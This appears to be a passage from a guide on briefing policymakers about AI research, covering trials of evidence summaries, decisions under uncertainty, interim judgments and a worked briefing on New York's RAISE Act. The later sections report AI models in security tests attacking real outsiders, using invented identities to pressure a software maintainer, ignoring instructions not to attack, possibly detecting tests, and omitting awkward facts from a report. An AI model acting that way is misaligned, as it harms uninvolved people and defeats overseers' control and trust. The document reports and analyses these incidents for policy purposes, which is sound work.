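Written summaries can also change how legislators talk about an issue. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) emailed 3,034 US state legislators and their staff up to 75 fact sheets of one or two pages over about a year during the pandemic. These legislators wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language than another 1,016 legislators who received no fact sheets. The result doesn't show whether the emails helped legislators understand the research or changed how they voted.

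Neither trial can show which part of its package worked. The mayors got a talk, a document and an invitation from an organisation they trusted, while the legislators got fact sheets chosen to match their current concerns, from researchers who answered their replies.

Trials that compare formats have mostly found small differences. *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2018) found only six randomised trials, and in most of them the formats did about equally well. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024), 331 local officials each saw one of four versions of a brief on obesity. Some versions told stories and some presented risks in simpler terms, but officials rated none significantly higher than the others.

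Placement mattered more in one of the trials that Petkovic and colleagues reviewed, in which 88 people who were writing medical guidelines saw one of two versions of a table. When the table itself included the period that a risk estimate covered, 58% answered a question about that period correctly, compared with 11% when the period was in a footnote. This is good evidence for putting a finding's conditions next to the finding.

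*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) tested which facts officials weigh by asking 1,713 US local officials to choose between imaginary programmes, such as free lawyers for tenants facing eviction. The study randomly varied 15 facts about each programme. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. The difference between evidence from a randomised experiment and evidence from a focus group was only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Favourable rather than unfavourable politics added 8.9 points, and lower costs added 5.7.

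Officials also thought that studies with large effects had better methods, although the methods varied at random. A large effect got over 10 points more support when stated as a percentage change than as a change in percentage points. The recruitment researcher could honestly write that errors rose by "50%" or by "two points", and the first would probably alarm her readers more. If she wrote "from 4% to 6%", they could see both.

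These results come from only the 0.7% of people contacted who took part, and nearly three quarters of them were Democrats or leaned that way. They conflict with a second experiment by Hjort and colleagues, in which 764 Brazilian officials would give up more to see the results of a larger study. This may be because the Brazilians saw just two facts about each study, its size and its location, while the Americans had 15 to weigh. If so, officials are more likely to notice one plain sentence about the strength of the evidence than a paragraph on methods.

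Officials also find it hard to judge how much a programme's results are worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked federal officials for the most they would pay for various imaginary programmes. The study sampled 192 people in 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Toma and Bell's estimates imply that when one programme did twice as much good as another, officials valued it only about 26% more. The figure rose to about 50% when officials saw two programmes side by side, and to about 44% when they saw the yearly cost per person helped, which they could have worked out themselves.

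Officials may have good reasons not to value a programme in exact proportion to its impact, but those reasons can't be the whole explanation, because simple aids changed their answers. This supports putting the options in one table and doing the division for the reader. If a monthly check costs a company €1,000 more a year than a six-monthly one and prevents 20 wrongful rejections, the table should show €50 per rejection prevented.

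All these trials dealt with subjects such as taxes, health and housing, where researchers can often measure how well a policy works. For many AI risks, nobody can measure this. The trials' lessons about layout probably still apply to AI briefings, because they concern how people read. It is less certain that officials weigh a forecast of a new kind of accident the way they weigh a measured effect.

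### Speaking to officials

Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he spent a couple of years working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills for about 75 legislators and randomly varied who received information. Zelizer (2019) reports in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that changing one member's mind can lead others to follow. A researcher who can get only one meeting should therefore ask for the member whom colleagues consult about technology.

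Who delivers the briefing also matters. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a non-partisan member of the legislature's staff influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists did. An hour spent making sure that a committee's staff can explain the finding may therefore achieve more than ten minutes with the chair. However, the experiments measured changes in legislators' positions, which don't prove that the legislators understood the bill.

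Hjort and colleagues' presenter had 45 minutes, but an official may give a visitor only 15 or 20. A sensible 20-minute plan is one minute for the main message and the decision it bears on, five for the evidence, two for the main doubt, and the rest for questions. The doubt has to come before the questions because the official may be called away. The researcher should also have a two-minute version ready in case the meeting is cut short.

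Katz advises officials not to ask for the most senior people, because the real experts are the analysts who do the work. So the person who ran the tests should attend, even if the institute's director does the introductions. Two or three people are enough.

Researchers can rehearse answers to five questions that the Federation of American Scientists lists for officials to ask anyone who proposes an AI policy. The first three cover who or what the proposer treats as the relevant actor, what evidence the proposal relies on, and which kind of risk is the main worry. The last two are harder, and ask what evidence would change the proposer's mind about the risk and whether it will arrive before the chance to act has passed. If the researcher doesn't know an answer, she should say so, promise one by a specific date and meet that date. She shouldn't guess, because the official is likely to record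 a guess as a finding.

Technical terms need plain substitutes, which she should prepare in advance because it is hard to find accurate ones while talking:

| Technical term | What to say |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | How hard the testers tried to get the model to do the task |
| Scaffold | The software that gives the model its tools and memory |
| Training compute | The amount of calculation it took to build the model |
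| A time horizon of 11 hours | It succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours |

If the statute uses a legal term such as "frontier model" or "general-purpose AI model", the researcher should use exactly that term even when a simpler one is available, because the simpler term may cover different systems.

A demonstration can show in a minute that something is possible, such as an AI agent escaping a test environment, but not how often it happens. Suppose an agent escaped in 2 of 50 runs. An official who watches a recording of one escape may conclude that agents routinely escape, while an official who watches a live run would probably see no escape and might conclude that they never do. The researcher should give the count before she plays the recording, show a failed run as well, and explain what help the agent had and which safeguards were off. None of the trials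 above tested a demonstration. But if large effects made the officials in Spohn and colleagues' trial think better of a study's methods, a dramatic recording may do the same.

### Drafting with a language model

Researchers facing a deadline may use a language model to turn a paper into a briefing. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 18 tasks, including writing a brief from a paper and judging whether the paper supported a claim. The test drew on 85 published papers whose authors had also written a policy brief on the same work. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the writing out of 100, giving Grok 3 a score of 87, GPT-4o 76 and the weakest model 66. On checking claims, the models scored between 76 and 86.

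Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are much more capable, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The four kinds of error that Wu and colleagues found still make a good checklist. Applied to a draft about Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method, they would look like this:

- Missing content: the draft gives the 15% score but leaves out the 3,000 hours of chip time and the lack of internet access.
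- Invented claims: the draft says the test "shows that AI cannot do research", which Epoch AI did not find.
- Wrong tone: the draft keeps phrases such as "self-distillation policy optimization" that the reader doesn't need.
- Vague recommendations: the draft ends by urging "robust oversight". In an analytic briefing the researcher should delete this, not sharpen it.

The researcher should trace every number and causal claim in the draft back to the paper by hand. A second model can help find unsupported sentences, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Newer models can also leave out awkward facts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in its write-up for Epoch AI's test.

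Some officials will paste a briefing into a chatbot and read only the summary, so the researcher can test a finished page the same way before she sends it. If the summary leaves out the range or the main assumption, she can move that point into the same sentence as the judgment and test the page again.

### Finding out whether it worked

ODNI considers it part of accuracy that readers receive the message the analyst intended. Polite thanks are poor evidence that they did, and even honest praise may be weak evidence. In Dodson and colleagues' trial, 87% of officials agreed that the brief was easy to understand, but only 42% said they were likely to use it. In the guideline trial, the two groups found their tables about equally easy to use, although one group did far better on the question about the time period.

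A better test is to ask questions that only someone who has understood can answer. Before sending the page, the researcher can give it to two people who know as little about the subject as the official does, take it away after five minutes, and ask:

- What does the writer think will happen, by when, and how likely is it?
- What is the weakest part of the evidence?
- What does the official have to decide?

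If both readers get the same question wrong, the problem is probably in the briefing. The researcher can't test an official this way, but she can ask a staffer, "How would you put this to your boss?" and check whether the answer leaves out a range or adds an "always" that wasn't in the briefing.

Use is harder to measure, and asking people about it can mislead. Petkovic and colleagues describe a trial with 108 Canadian public health departments, some of which received emails pointing them to research on children's weight. The departments that received the emails did not report relying more on research, but they did adopt more evidence-based programmes and policies. Hjort and colleagues also looked at what municipalities did, and Scott and colleagues looked at what legislators posted.

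The recruitment researcher can do this on a small scale. Before she sends the page, she writes down what would count as use: a question from the drafters about her method, a reference to her study, or a line in the template about checks in the first months. She then looks for these when the Commission publishes its guidance. Unlike the trials, her test has no comparison group, so a line about early checks may be there because other people asked for it. A distinctive detail, such as her third-month figure, would be stronger evidence that someone used her work.

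It is normal to get no reply to a briefing. Scott and colleagues sent fact sheets to a list of thousands of legislators and staff, and each sheet led to about two real exchanges on average, such as a request for a meeting or for answers to questions. A reply that disputes one of the assumptions is a better sign than a warm thank-you, because it shows that somebody read far enough to disagree. The drafters may also understand the page perfectly and choose six-monthly checks because small companies can't afford monthly ones, and the briefing has still succeeded if they knew what they were giving up.

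## Briefing when the research will not be ready in time

The recruitment researcher had her results before the European Commission was likely to stop taking evidence. Many AI researchers won't have theirs in time, because a careful study of a new model can take longer than the official has. They have to decide whether to ask the official to wait or to send what they can say now.

### The evidence dilemma

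Officials face the same choice when they make rules, an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early on thin evidence and waiting too long for better evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that waiting could make the harm impossible to prevent, for instance if AI capabilities advance suddenly.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma mainly to gaps in scientific understanding, such as the evaluation gap, and to companies' secrecy about their models. Waiting may help close the scientific gaps, because research continues, but it does little about secrecy unless somebody makes the companies share more. Models also improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years, so by the time strong evidence about one model arrives, officials may be dealing with its successors.

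### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, as California was arguing over SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence for any "highly committal policy" meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws made without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also pointed out that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in US and EU rules. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a few days later, saying policy must rest on empirical evidence and science.

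Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, partly because companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of a new kind of accident until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also spent years calling for more research to delay regulation.

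Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties it did not disclose. The signatories later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. These ties don't show that the signatories' argument is wrong.

The most useful part of their reply for a briefing is the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food companies. Process rules govern how developers work, as a requirement to print nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak science can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering models,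 reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks. In February 2025 they credited the EU with nine of these in full and the US with one. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include some of the others.

They expect two objections. Companies may find the paperwork a burden, but the largest developers had already promised to do the most expensive parts. The information might also lead to stricter rules later, but only if policymakers conclude from it that stricter rules are necessary.

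The other side can fairly answer that it never opposed such measures. The 2024 statement asked for more transparency, reports of harm after release and an early warning system, and suggested a registry of capable models. It reserved the high standard for highly committal rules. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't paralyse governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises what AI researchers across the world agree on, also asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

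So the remaining dispute is mostly about restrictive rules against harms that nobody has yet seen, and it depends partly on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts predictions from modelling and simulation as well as observed harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

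A process rule can also act as a temporary ban. For example, a rule that requires an outside assessment before release prevents release for four months if the assessment takes that long. A researcher should therefore tell the official what each rule would stop companies from doing and for how long, whatever the rule is called.

The psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias propose testing remedies while research on the harm continues. Under their "minimum viable evidence" approach, as the University of Cambridge describes it, a panel decides how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing. The panel would ask for less evidence if a company obstructed independent research. That would remove the company's incentive to obstruct it, but the panel would still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

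### When a study is worth waiting for

One way to answer that is to ask whether the study could change the decision. Suppose a regulator has to choose between a light rule and a strict one for AI agents. If the risk is real, the light rule leads to a loss of 100. If it isn't, the strict rule leads to a loss of 20. A correct choice leads to no loss. A researcher estimates a 30% chance that the risk is real.

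| | Cost if the risk is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rule | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Strict rule | 0 | 20 | 14 |

If *p* is the likelihood, the light rule has an expected cost of 100*p* and the strict rule 20(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 20/120, or about 17%. Above that, the strict rule is better, so at 30% the regulator should choose it.

Now suppose that one of two studies could be ready some months later. Each has two possible results, both equally likely:

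| Study | Likelihood after the result | Light rule | Strict rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 | 16 | Strict |
| A | 40% | 40 | 12 | Strict |
| B | 10% | 10 | 18 | Light |
| B | 50% | 50 | 10 | Strict |

The regulator would choose the strict rule whatever Study A found, so the study is worth nothing for this decision, even if the research is excellent. Study B could change the choice. After either result, the better rule has an expected cost of 10, compared with 14 for deciding now, so the study saves 4 on average and is worth waiting for only if the delay costs less than 4. Even a perfect study, which would always lead to the right choice, could save no more than 14.

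The cost of delay depends on which rule applies in the meantime. Suppose the rule will last five years, costs build up evenly, and the light rule applies while the regulator waits. During the wait, the expected cost builds up at a rate that would total 30 over the five years, instead of 14. A longer wait also leaves less time to benefit from the study. Waiting six months for Study B lowers the total expected cost from 14 to 12, waiting 12 months leaves it at 14, and waiting 18 months raises it to 16.

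The official should supply the 100 and the 20, since they involve values as well as facts, and much of the dispute over evidence may really be about these numbers. If the loss from the harm would be 1,000, the strict rule is better at any likelihood above 2%, and Study B can no longer change the decision. If that loss is 100 but the strict rule would waste 60, the threshold rises to 37.5%. The light rule is then the better choice today, Study B saves 10, and waiting with the light rule in place adds no loss. So someone who fears catastrophe and someone who fears overregulation could agree on the 30% likelihood and still disagree about whether to wait.

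The researcher should supply the likelihoods, including what she would believe after each possible result. Her estimates after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to her present estimate. In Study B, two equally likely results would leave her at 10% or 50%, so her present estimate should be 30%. If she expects to be more worried whatever the study finds, she should raise her estimate now.

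### Sending an interim judgment

If the study won't be ready, the researcher can send an interim judgment by the deadline, name the results that would change it, and say when she will update it. Bobby W. (2019), in *The Limits of Prediction*, recommends something similar to his fellow CIA analysts. He argues that managers should reward informed speculation instead of "waiting for more reporting", but he also warns against the habit of simply making a call. He suggests conditional judgments, which hold as long as certain factors stay the same. Analysts and policymakers should then periodically review the signs they have agreed to watch.

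Suppose the researcher who doubts California's threshold plans to test 30 models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, to see how many outscore the typical model above the threshold. She thinks four or more would show that the definition is too narrow. The department will probably close its next form around 1 June 2027, and she won't finish until November. By May she has tested eight models, chosen at random from the 30, and one has outscored the typical model above the threshold.

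She can calculate how likely it is that at least three of the other 22 will be exceptions too. If every model has the same unknown chance of being one, and she starts by treating all values of that chance as equally plausible, the answer is about 67%. The same method gives about 15% if none of the next ten is an exception, and about 88% if two are. She could write:

"After 8 of 30 planned tests, our interim estimate is about a 65% chance that at least four models below the threshold will outscore the typical model above it. If none of the next ten does, we will lower this to about 15%. If two do, we will raise it to about 90%. We will send the full results in January 2028."

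Choosing the eight at random matters because the early results would exaggerate the problem if she had started with the models she suspected of being exceptions.

| Product | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Interim judgment | Late May 2027 | Present likelihood, reasons for her confidence, results that would change it |
| Short notice | Within a few days of one of those results | The result and the new likelihood |
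| Full update | January 2028 | Finished study, with the old and new judgments side by side |

The department will have finished its report by January, but legislators' staff can still use the results.

Naming the results in advance also makes it harder for anyone, including the researcher, to explain them away afterwards. Bobby W. says policymakers often read events as good news for their own policies, and that agreed signs can help to correct this. He also recalls a panel that the CIA's director asked in 1983 to review intelligence judgments made before major surprises. The worst judgments had forecast a single outcome based on the prevailing wisdom, usually that things would go on as before. A researcher writing an interim judgment can easily make the same mistake, because they haven't yet seen much evidence of change. With the 65% figure, the department at least knows that there is a 35%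 chance of the opposite result.

The official may read only the interim judgment, so the researcher should put the word "interim" and the number of tests in the same sentence as the likelihood. If the early results are too few to change her initial estimate, she should send nothing.

### Rapid advice in the pandemic and from the AI report

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the government faster than research normally allows. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* praises SAGE for giving high-quality advice at "extreme pace". But according to the Inquiry's text, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE had no systematic way to ensure it covered enough fields. It recruited people through existing networks, and they had to find time away from their normal jobs. The governments of Scotland,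 Wales and Northern Ireland at first had no clear way to access its advice.

Some of the early advice was also wrong. The BBC reports that key advisers admitted they had underestimated how fast Covid was spreading. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said scientists had been wrong to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections, which was the plan until mid-March 2020. The Institute for Government notes the Inquiry's finding that scientists were wrong to advise against early lockdowns, and criticises how little civil servants' advice was challenged. The Inquiry concluded that the UK governments' failure to act sooner could have caused more than 20,000 deaths (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*).

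In an epidemic, a small error in the estimated growth rate soon becomes a large error in the expected number of cases. If cases double every three days and advisers assume six, then after 12 days there are four times as many cases as they expected. Ministers who said they were "following the science" had little reason to ask what would happen if an assumption like that failed. Advisers can prompt that question by stating the assumption beside the recommendation, along with the first sign that would show it was wrong.

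Epidemic forecasters also find out quickly when they are wrong, because new cases and deaths are reported every day. Many AI risks produce only a few incidents a year, and companies may not disclose them, so a mistaken interim judgment about AI could stand for much longer. AI researchers therefore have more need than SAGE did to look deliberately for contrary evidence. They also tend to consult people they already know. Before a deadline arrives, a research group can list a few people from other fields and with other views who have agreed to comment within two days.

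The *International AI Safety Report* has tried a slower form of rapid advice by adding shorter "Key Updates" to its annual report. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that one report a year could not keep up with the field. The first update, on capabilities and what they imply for risk, came out on 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025), almost nine months after the first Report. The second followed 41 days later and covered safeguards and risk management (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

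The Key Updates are quick by the standards of international scientific reports. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has produced six main reports in 37 years, and that the full AI Report takes more than a hundred people many months. It argues that the AI field should put more effort into building consensus, which policymakers can rely on more safely than on one team's view. But the Key Updates, like the Report, are published on their own schedule. An official who had to decide in July 2025 had only January's Report, and a small team that can write in a week is most useful in that situation.

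### Correcting a briefing

Interim judgments will often need changing, and so will some that seemed final. ODNI requires analysts to say when a major judgment has changed and to make clear how new information or different reasoning led to the change. The explanation can be brief, and in regular reports such as daily crisis updates, analysts need only mention judgments that have changed. ODNI also warns them not to let earlier judgments constrain them unduly when new developments call for a change.

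The distinction between new information and different reasoning is worth keeping in AI briefings because it helps the official judge what else to doubt. If a researcher changed her assessment because of a new model, her other judgments from the same period may also be out of date. If she changed it because she had made a mistake, the official should question other figures she produced the same way.

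A correction should give the old judgment, the new one, the reason, and the effect on the decision. Suppose the researcher who gave the regulator the 30% estimate finds an error in it. She could write: "Correction to our briefing of 20 May. We put the likelihood at 30% and now put it at 12%. We had counted one incident twice, because two news reports gave it different dates. On your cost figures, the light rule is now the better choice (12 against about 18)."

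How urgent the correction is depends on which side of 17% the new figure falls. At 12% the correction reverses the decision, so she should phone the official before she emails. If the new figure were 22%, the strict rule would still be better, and a prompt email would be enough. Either way, she should send the correction to everyone who received the original and ask them to pass it on. She should also replace the version on her website, but keep the old one available and marked as out of date, because an official may already have cited it.

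The CIA recently showed how not to retract or revise earlier work. On 20 February 2026 its director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 papers from the previous decade to be retracted or substantially revised, after a presidential advisory board had reviewed hundreds. The CIA (2026) released redacted versions of three, from 2015, 2020 and 2021. In his announcement, Ratcliffe accused them of lacking impartiality but did not explain which judgments were wrong or what evidence contradicted them. Stabile, in *Pulling Reports Playing Politics*, argues that one of them, on women in white supremacist violence, contained strong analysis and was withdrawn because of the administration's political agenda. Because Ratcliffe did not identify an error, readers had no simple way to decide between these accounts.

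Some corrections may reduce an official's trust in a researcher, but Bobby W. cites the statistician Nate Silver's finding that forecasters do better when they have to answer for their accuracy, because it makes them update more often. Promising an update in the first briefing also makes a later change look planned.

### Building a review into the rule

Instead of choosing between deciding now and waiting for Study B, the regulator could adopt the strict rule now and review it when the study is finished. If the study takes six months and the five-year costs are the same as before, the strict rule has an expected cost of 1.4 in the first six months, and the better rule then costs 9 over the remaining four and a half years. The total is 10.4, compared with 12 for waiting and 14 for adopting the strict rule without a review.

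This works only if the regulator can undo the rule cheaply. Half the time, Study B will lead the regulator to switch to the light rule. If switching costs more than 3.2, waiting is better than adopting the strict rule and reviewing it, assuming that the regulator can tighten a light rule later at no extra cost. Companies can't recover money spent on test laboratories, and auditors who earn a living from the rule will lobby to keep it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that early policy choices are hard to reverse for similar reasons. Researchers should estimate the cost of leaving each option as well as the cost of adopting it.

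A review clause needs a date, a body to carry out the review, a source of evidence, and a default that applies if nobody acts. California's SB 53 has an annual date, a responsible department and a list of things to consider, but the old threshold stays if the Legislature does nothing. Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses unless legislators renew it. The default matters because governments often miss their own deadlines, as the Commission did with the high-risk guidelines. The researcher can tell the official which error each default makes more likely without recommending either.

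A rule can also name an event that triggers a review or a stricter duty. The first *International AI Safety Report* describes frameworks in which new evidence of a risk triggers particular safety measures, and others in which developers must provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a "blueprint" matching conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a capability is might still agree on what to do if it appears.

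Triggers depend on good measurement, which is difficult in AI. Developers might tune a model to stay just below a test score, and a test may stop working, as Epoch AI's did after newer models had probably seen the human method in training. So the rule should include a review date as well as a trigger, and it should let the regulator change the test without a new law.

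## A worked briefing for one deadline

The briefing in this section is fictional, as are the researcher, the official and their emails, but the law, the AI test and the figures are real. Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 an official in New York is drafting guidance on the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, developers of the most powerful AI models will have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The official asks a researcher, "Should incidents during outside testing count?", meaning tests run by someone other than the company that built the model.

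He is thinking of a July test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against a real software project and its maintainer.

### What the Act already settles

"Should" asks for a policy choice, so she first checks what the Act leaves open. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

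- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The Act keeps that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model leads to a death or injury.
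- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth mentions testing, and it excludes only deception that appears in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The Act has no general exemption for tests, so if a model caused a death during an outside test, its developer would have to report it.

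The July incident probably still falls outside all four. AISI found no resulting harm, which rules out the first three. Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic, which probably rules out the fourth. The exception for evaluations hardly matters, because AISI was measuring hacking ability, not trying to provoke deception. The official's question about testing is therefore easier to answer than the question of how to treat serious conduct that harms nobody and deceives someone other than the developer. She rewrites his question as "Which incidents during outside testing already count, and what would each way of writing the guidance include or leave out?"

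The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In outside testing, the tester usually knows first. AISI detected the activity on 28 July and published its account on 4 August. A developer that learned of it only from that account would have had until 7 August to report it, ten days after AISI detected the activity.

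The duty covers every "frontier developer" regardless of revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, although only large ones have to register and publish a safety framework. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers' lawyers will therefore read the guidance closely.

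### The office in charge and the days left

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, will receive the reports. It opened its registration portal on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The attorney general, who enforces the law, announced a dedicated unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

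DIGIT can also issue regulations, which Wiley notes may add reporting requirements. Guidance can explain the four kinds of incident, but adding a fifth would probably require a regulation or a new law.

The researcher finds no consultation notice or closing date for guidance on incidents, so she asks the official drafting it. Suppose he replies that his draft goes to the department's lawyers on Friday 11 December.

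| Date | What happens | Days after his question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | Her page has to arrive | 3 |
| 11 December 2026 | The draft goes to the lawyers | 4 |
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect | 25 |
| 4 January 2027 | Earliest day on which a 72-hour limit could run out | 28 |
| 1 January 2028 | DIGIT's yearly reports begin, with any changes it recommends to the Act | 390 |

The implementation date is 25 days away, but the cut-off date is in only three days. If she misses it, her evidence could still support a later regulation or DIGIT's first yearly report.

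### What the two investigations add

The basic counts come from UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times on seven models. To find the limits of what the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, a model acted without permission against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

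In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI also reported two faults of its own. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the task within its intended scope, and AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone.

AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines possible causes of the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, so the researchers replayed the worst run without internet access and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes on its earlier work, showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it increasingly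 answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Six of the eight tried at least once to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other four in 8% or fewer. This is the most useful part of the October report for the official, because it makes what happened in July look less like a rare event or one company's problem. But the scenarios were all hacking exercises that began after failed attempts, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

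Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, the same day as AISI's report. It covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped, while AISI's October team concentrated on the worst one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". Because a company has reason to play down its own model's faults, Anthropic's description is fairly strong support for AISI's account of what happened.

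This support is weaker than a separate investigation would provide, because the two teams shared findings as they worked. The teams also disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or the models may have become better at noticing tests, which Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of samples, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

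### From findings to a likelihood

What happened in July matters for the guidance mainly if something similar could happen again, so the researcher forecasts the chance of a repeat. She will count it as a repeat if, during 2027, a tester or developer publicly confirms that a model in an outside test acted without permission against real people or organisations.

She counts two cases in 2026. One is AISI's, and the other is a group of four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. She treats the four as one case because the same partner built all four evaluations. She could reasonably leave them out, since building a test for a developer is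 not quite the same as testing its model independently.

The steady-rate formula used for the AI Office forecast gives an 86% chance of at least one case in 2027 at a rate of two a year, and 63% at one a year. Because AISI is adding network controls and real-time monitoring, she also tries one case every two years, which gives 39%. She settles on 60%, with a range of 40–85%. She has low confidence in this figure because she has only two cases, both from the same year, and one is doubtful.

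Her reading of the Act also depends on assumptions:

- Deceiving an outsider is not deceiving "the frontier developer". If the department's lawyers disagree, July's incident could already count, provided it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.
- The Act covers Mythos 5. The state has not named any models, and the law applies only to those that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. If the Act doesn't cover it, July is still a fair example of what a covered model might do.
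- Testers and developers will go on publishing such incidents. If they stop, the chance of another public case falls, but the chance of another case does not.

### The first draft

This was her first attempt at the main paragraph:

> In July, Mythos 5 escaped from a UK government test and attacked a software developer. It attacks 60% of the time, even when it is told not to, and Anthropic has admitted "a severe form of dishonesty". There is a serious possibility that this will happen again, and we have high confidence that another attack is likely. New York must close the testing loophole before 1 January.

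Nearly every phrase comes from something true, and the paragraph would still mislead the official.

### The final page

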